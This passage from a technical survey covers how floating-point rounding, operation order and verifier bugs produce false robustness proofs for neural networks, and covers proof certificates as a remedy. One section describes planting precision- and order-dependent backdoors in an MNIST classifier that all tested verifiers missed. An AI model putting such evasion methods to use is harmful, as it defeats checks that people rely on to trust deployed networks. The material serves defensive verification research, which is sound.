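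Jia and Rinard found such image pairs for several of PyTorch's convolution implementations. Each implementation rounds differently and so has its own counterexamples. They also made CROWN return wrong results, but to do so they had to design the network's architecture and weights themselves.

A search for the largest verified radius is especially vulnerable to rounding errors because its last proofs have margins close to 0. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked such radii on an unmodified MNIST network, using β-CROWN as the verifier and Euclidean distance. They found misclassified inputs inside the computed radius for up to 15% of the images. The distance calculation behind that figure is also subject to rounding error. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the distance to lie within the radius, the success rate was lower but still above zero.

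At a fixed ε, rounding seems to matter much less for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that multiplies ε by a bound on how fast the margin can change. The certifier is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so any false proof had to come from rounding in the network. Murray found false proofs for three image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no false proofs.

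An adversary who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of 10,000 images were still certified as robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, the attack found a misclassified image within that radius. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false proofs, or 7.9% of the proofs issued.

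The same trick works on the example network. Suppose it computes B's score as (ReLU(z1) + 1,000,000) + (ReLU(z2) + 1,000,000) − 2,000,000. Single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so at (0.595, 0) each bracket rounds to 1,000,000.625. B's score becomes 1.25, and the network outputs B. The true score is 1.19, and a verifier that uses real arithmetic correctly proves robustness at ε = 0.595.

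### The same network on different machines

The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions. At the input (0.59999996, 0.50000012), the example network gave a tie when the program added the two ReLU outputs and then compared the sum with 1.2. Subtracting the outputs from 1.2 one at a time, still in single precision, gives a margin of 6 × 10^−8, so A wins.

In practice the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and it may vary between runs on parallel hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed.

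To show the difference, they planted backdoors in an MNIST classifier. Each backdoor contains a neuron whose output depends on how the machine calculates. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The neuron's output determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One backdoored network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time.

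Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, in ten configurations on five such networks. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of additions. All ten detected the easiest one because their bounds happened to cover its harmful output. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, but a verifier said to cover every order should still have found it.

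The experiment shows that a proof is poor protection against a supplier who knows where the network will run. Analysing the network in exact arithmetic would not reveal the backdoor, because it is absent from the real-valued network. These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not measure how often an honestly trained network behaves differently after deployment.

### Wrong proofs caused by bugs

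In the competition, the correct answer to a query is usually unknown, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results from SobolBox, two from CORA and five from NeuralSAT, which settled 2,437 queries correctly. The incorrect results may include refutations with a missing counterexample.

A large error can be mistaken for a success, as in an earlier case from 2023. Marabou reported proofs for all the queries in a vision-transformer benchmark for which no tool had found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

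SoundnessBench avoids this difficulty by using networks with planted counterexamples, so any proof on a query with a planted counterexample must be wrong. It tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. On the networks with average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for ten of the 20 planted queries when splitting ReLUs. Both tools used the library auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring groups overlapped or had gaps between them. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

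The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with tanh activations and 19 on vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected that its interaction with the Gurobi solver was responsible, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version produced no false proofs on the tanh networks and no longer supported the transformers. PyRAT produced none on the networks it supported.

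No tool reported a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. Bugs therefore seem more likely in code for less common operations, although α,β-CROWN gave one wrong result on SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition. Agreement between two verifiers can also be weak evidence because they may share faulty code, as the auto_LiRPA bug shows.

Translating logic formulas into networks, as in the proof of NP-completeness, also produces queries with known answers. The 2025 competition included 100 such queries, half with counterexamples and half without.

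### Safer bounds and thresholds

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up (outward rounding). Jin and colleagues recommend this for computing certified radii. If the true lower bound is 0.12345678 and the format keeps four digits, the verifier stores 0.1234 rather than 0.1235.

Outward rounding can also cover the network's own rounding errors, but only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals computed with one order of addition can miss results the network produces when it adds the same numbers in another order. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. The practical solution is to fix the order in the deployed software.

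Verifiers that account for rounding vary widely in how many proofs they lose by doing so. Murray's method separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the ball, and proves robustness only if the margin exceeds this amount as well. The method rejected every proof that his attacks had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It reduced verified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network, lost most of its proofs on most of the same networks in single precision. Murray's method works only for dense networks and Euclidean distance, and most of the test networks were trained in a way that makes such bounds tight.

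A simpler precaution is to require the margin to exceed a small threshold τ instead of 0. The threshold has to cover the largest possible rounding error. *TAO* (2025) gives a standard bound for adding n numbers one after another:

error ≤ γ · (|x1| + … + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision. For the example network near ε = 0.6, the error given by this formula and the rounding errors in z1, z2 and the bias add up to about 4 × 10^−7. A threshold of 10^−6 is therefore enough and lowers the largest provable ε only from 0.6 to 0.5999995.

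But the threshold has to suit the network. For a sum of 1,000 terms of size 1, the bound on the rounding error is 0.06, and later layers can amplify the error. For the altered example network that adds and subtracts millions, the formula gives a bound of about 1. Jin and colleagues likewise warn against subtracting a fixed safety margin from a certified radius. Rounding errors in their experiments ranged from 10^−13 to 10^3, and some attacks succeeded even within a radius 0.1 smaller than the certified one.

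A verifier can also check the program that runs the network, with its actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also 121 false alarms.

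### Proof certificates

Neither rounding nor thresholds protect against bugs in the verifier. Proving a verifier correct would be very difficult because these programs are large and heavily optimised. Instead, the verifier can record the reasons for its verdict in a proof certificate, which a much smaller program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for Marabou.

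The certificate has the same tree structure as the search. At each split, the checker confirms that the two children assume opposite states of the same ReLU. At each leaf, it needs evidence that no counterexample satisfies the linear constraints.

By Farkas' lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get an impossible statement, such as 1.2 ≤ 1. If the system also contains equations, their multipliers may have either sign. The list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, is short evidence that the system has no solution.

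For the example network at ε = 0.5, let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs. A counterexample must satisfy y1 + y2 ≥ 1.2. The search tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | ReLU constraints | Input limits and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y1 = 0, y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 | x1 ≤ 0.5 (times 0.5), −x2 ≤ 0.5 (times 0.5) | y1 + y2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = 0 | x1 ≤ 0.5 (times 1), x2 ≤ 0.5 (times 1) | y1 + y2 ≤ 1 |
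| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 0.5 (times 2) | y1 + y2 ≤ 1 |

All the ReLU constraints have multiplier 1. Each leaf contradicts y1 + y2 ≥ 1.2, so the property holds. The same multipliers prove that the margin is at least 0.2. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the term "dual bound certificate" for a vector that proves such a bound.

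Marabou needs multipliers only for the equations. The checker adds the multiplied equations and uses the bounds on each variable to find the largest possible value of the result. The equations require this result to be 0, so if its largest possible value is negative, the leaf has no solution. Slightly inaccurate multipliers still work as long as that value stays below 0, so the verifier can find them with fast floating-point arithmetic and leave exact arithmetic to the checker. If rounding errors make the proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

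The certificate must also justify any bounds l and u that the verifier deduced. In the first leaf above, the upper line for y2 depends on z2 lying between −1 and 1. Marabou records each such deduction as a lemma, with its own vector and the rule used.

A verdict also applies only to the exact query that was checked. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) replaces the condition "margin below 0" with "margin at most −1/12" in a worked example, because its constraints can't express strict inequalities. A certificate for the new query does not rule out a margin of −0.05. Defining a counterexample as a margin of at most 0 avoids this gap.

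### Proof sizes and checking times

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured how large Marabou's proofs are and removed lemmas that the final proof did not need. The table gives averages over queries that every version solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | After removal | Checking time | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
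| CORA (MNIST only) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

Removing lemmas added 7% to 20% to the verification time on these benchmarks but saved memory. Without removal, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries exceeded 16 GB. A simpler version of the method avoided all 57 memory failures and raised the number of settled queries from 123 to 151, with a limit of five hours per query. Competition results show that α,β-CROWN is much faster on ACAS Xu, but it runs on a GPU and produces no certificates of this kind.

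The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it may have rounding errors and bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that its use of Farkas' lemma is correct and that ReLU splits cover every case, but left the proof of the complete checker to future work.

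On 90 robot-navigation proofs, the original checker took an average of 0.05 seconds and the new one 106 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. Marabou took 0.92 seconds to find each proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the checkers to data structures they chose to make the new checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

Better engineering probably cannot keep every certificate short. According to the 2022 paper on proof production, if every true property had a polynomial-size certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because their size depends on the number of splits.

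A valid certificate also leaves some errors undetected. The Imandra checker receives the equations and bounds that Marabou used, so it cannot detect a mistake in translating the network file into those equations. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by defining the network inside the theorem prover Lean and using that definition both to run the network and to compute its bounds. Certificates about real arithmetic do not cover rounding errors in the deployed network, which need a separate bound.
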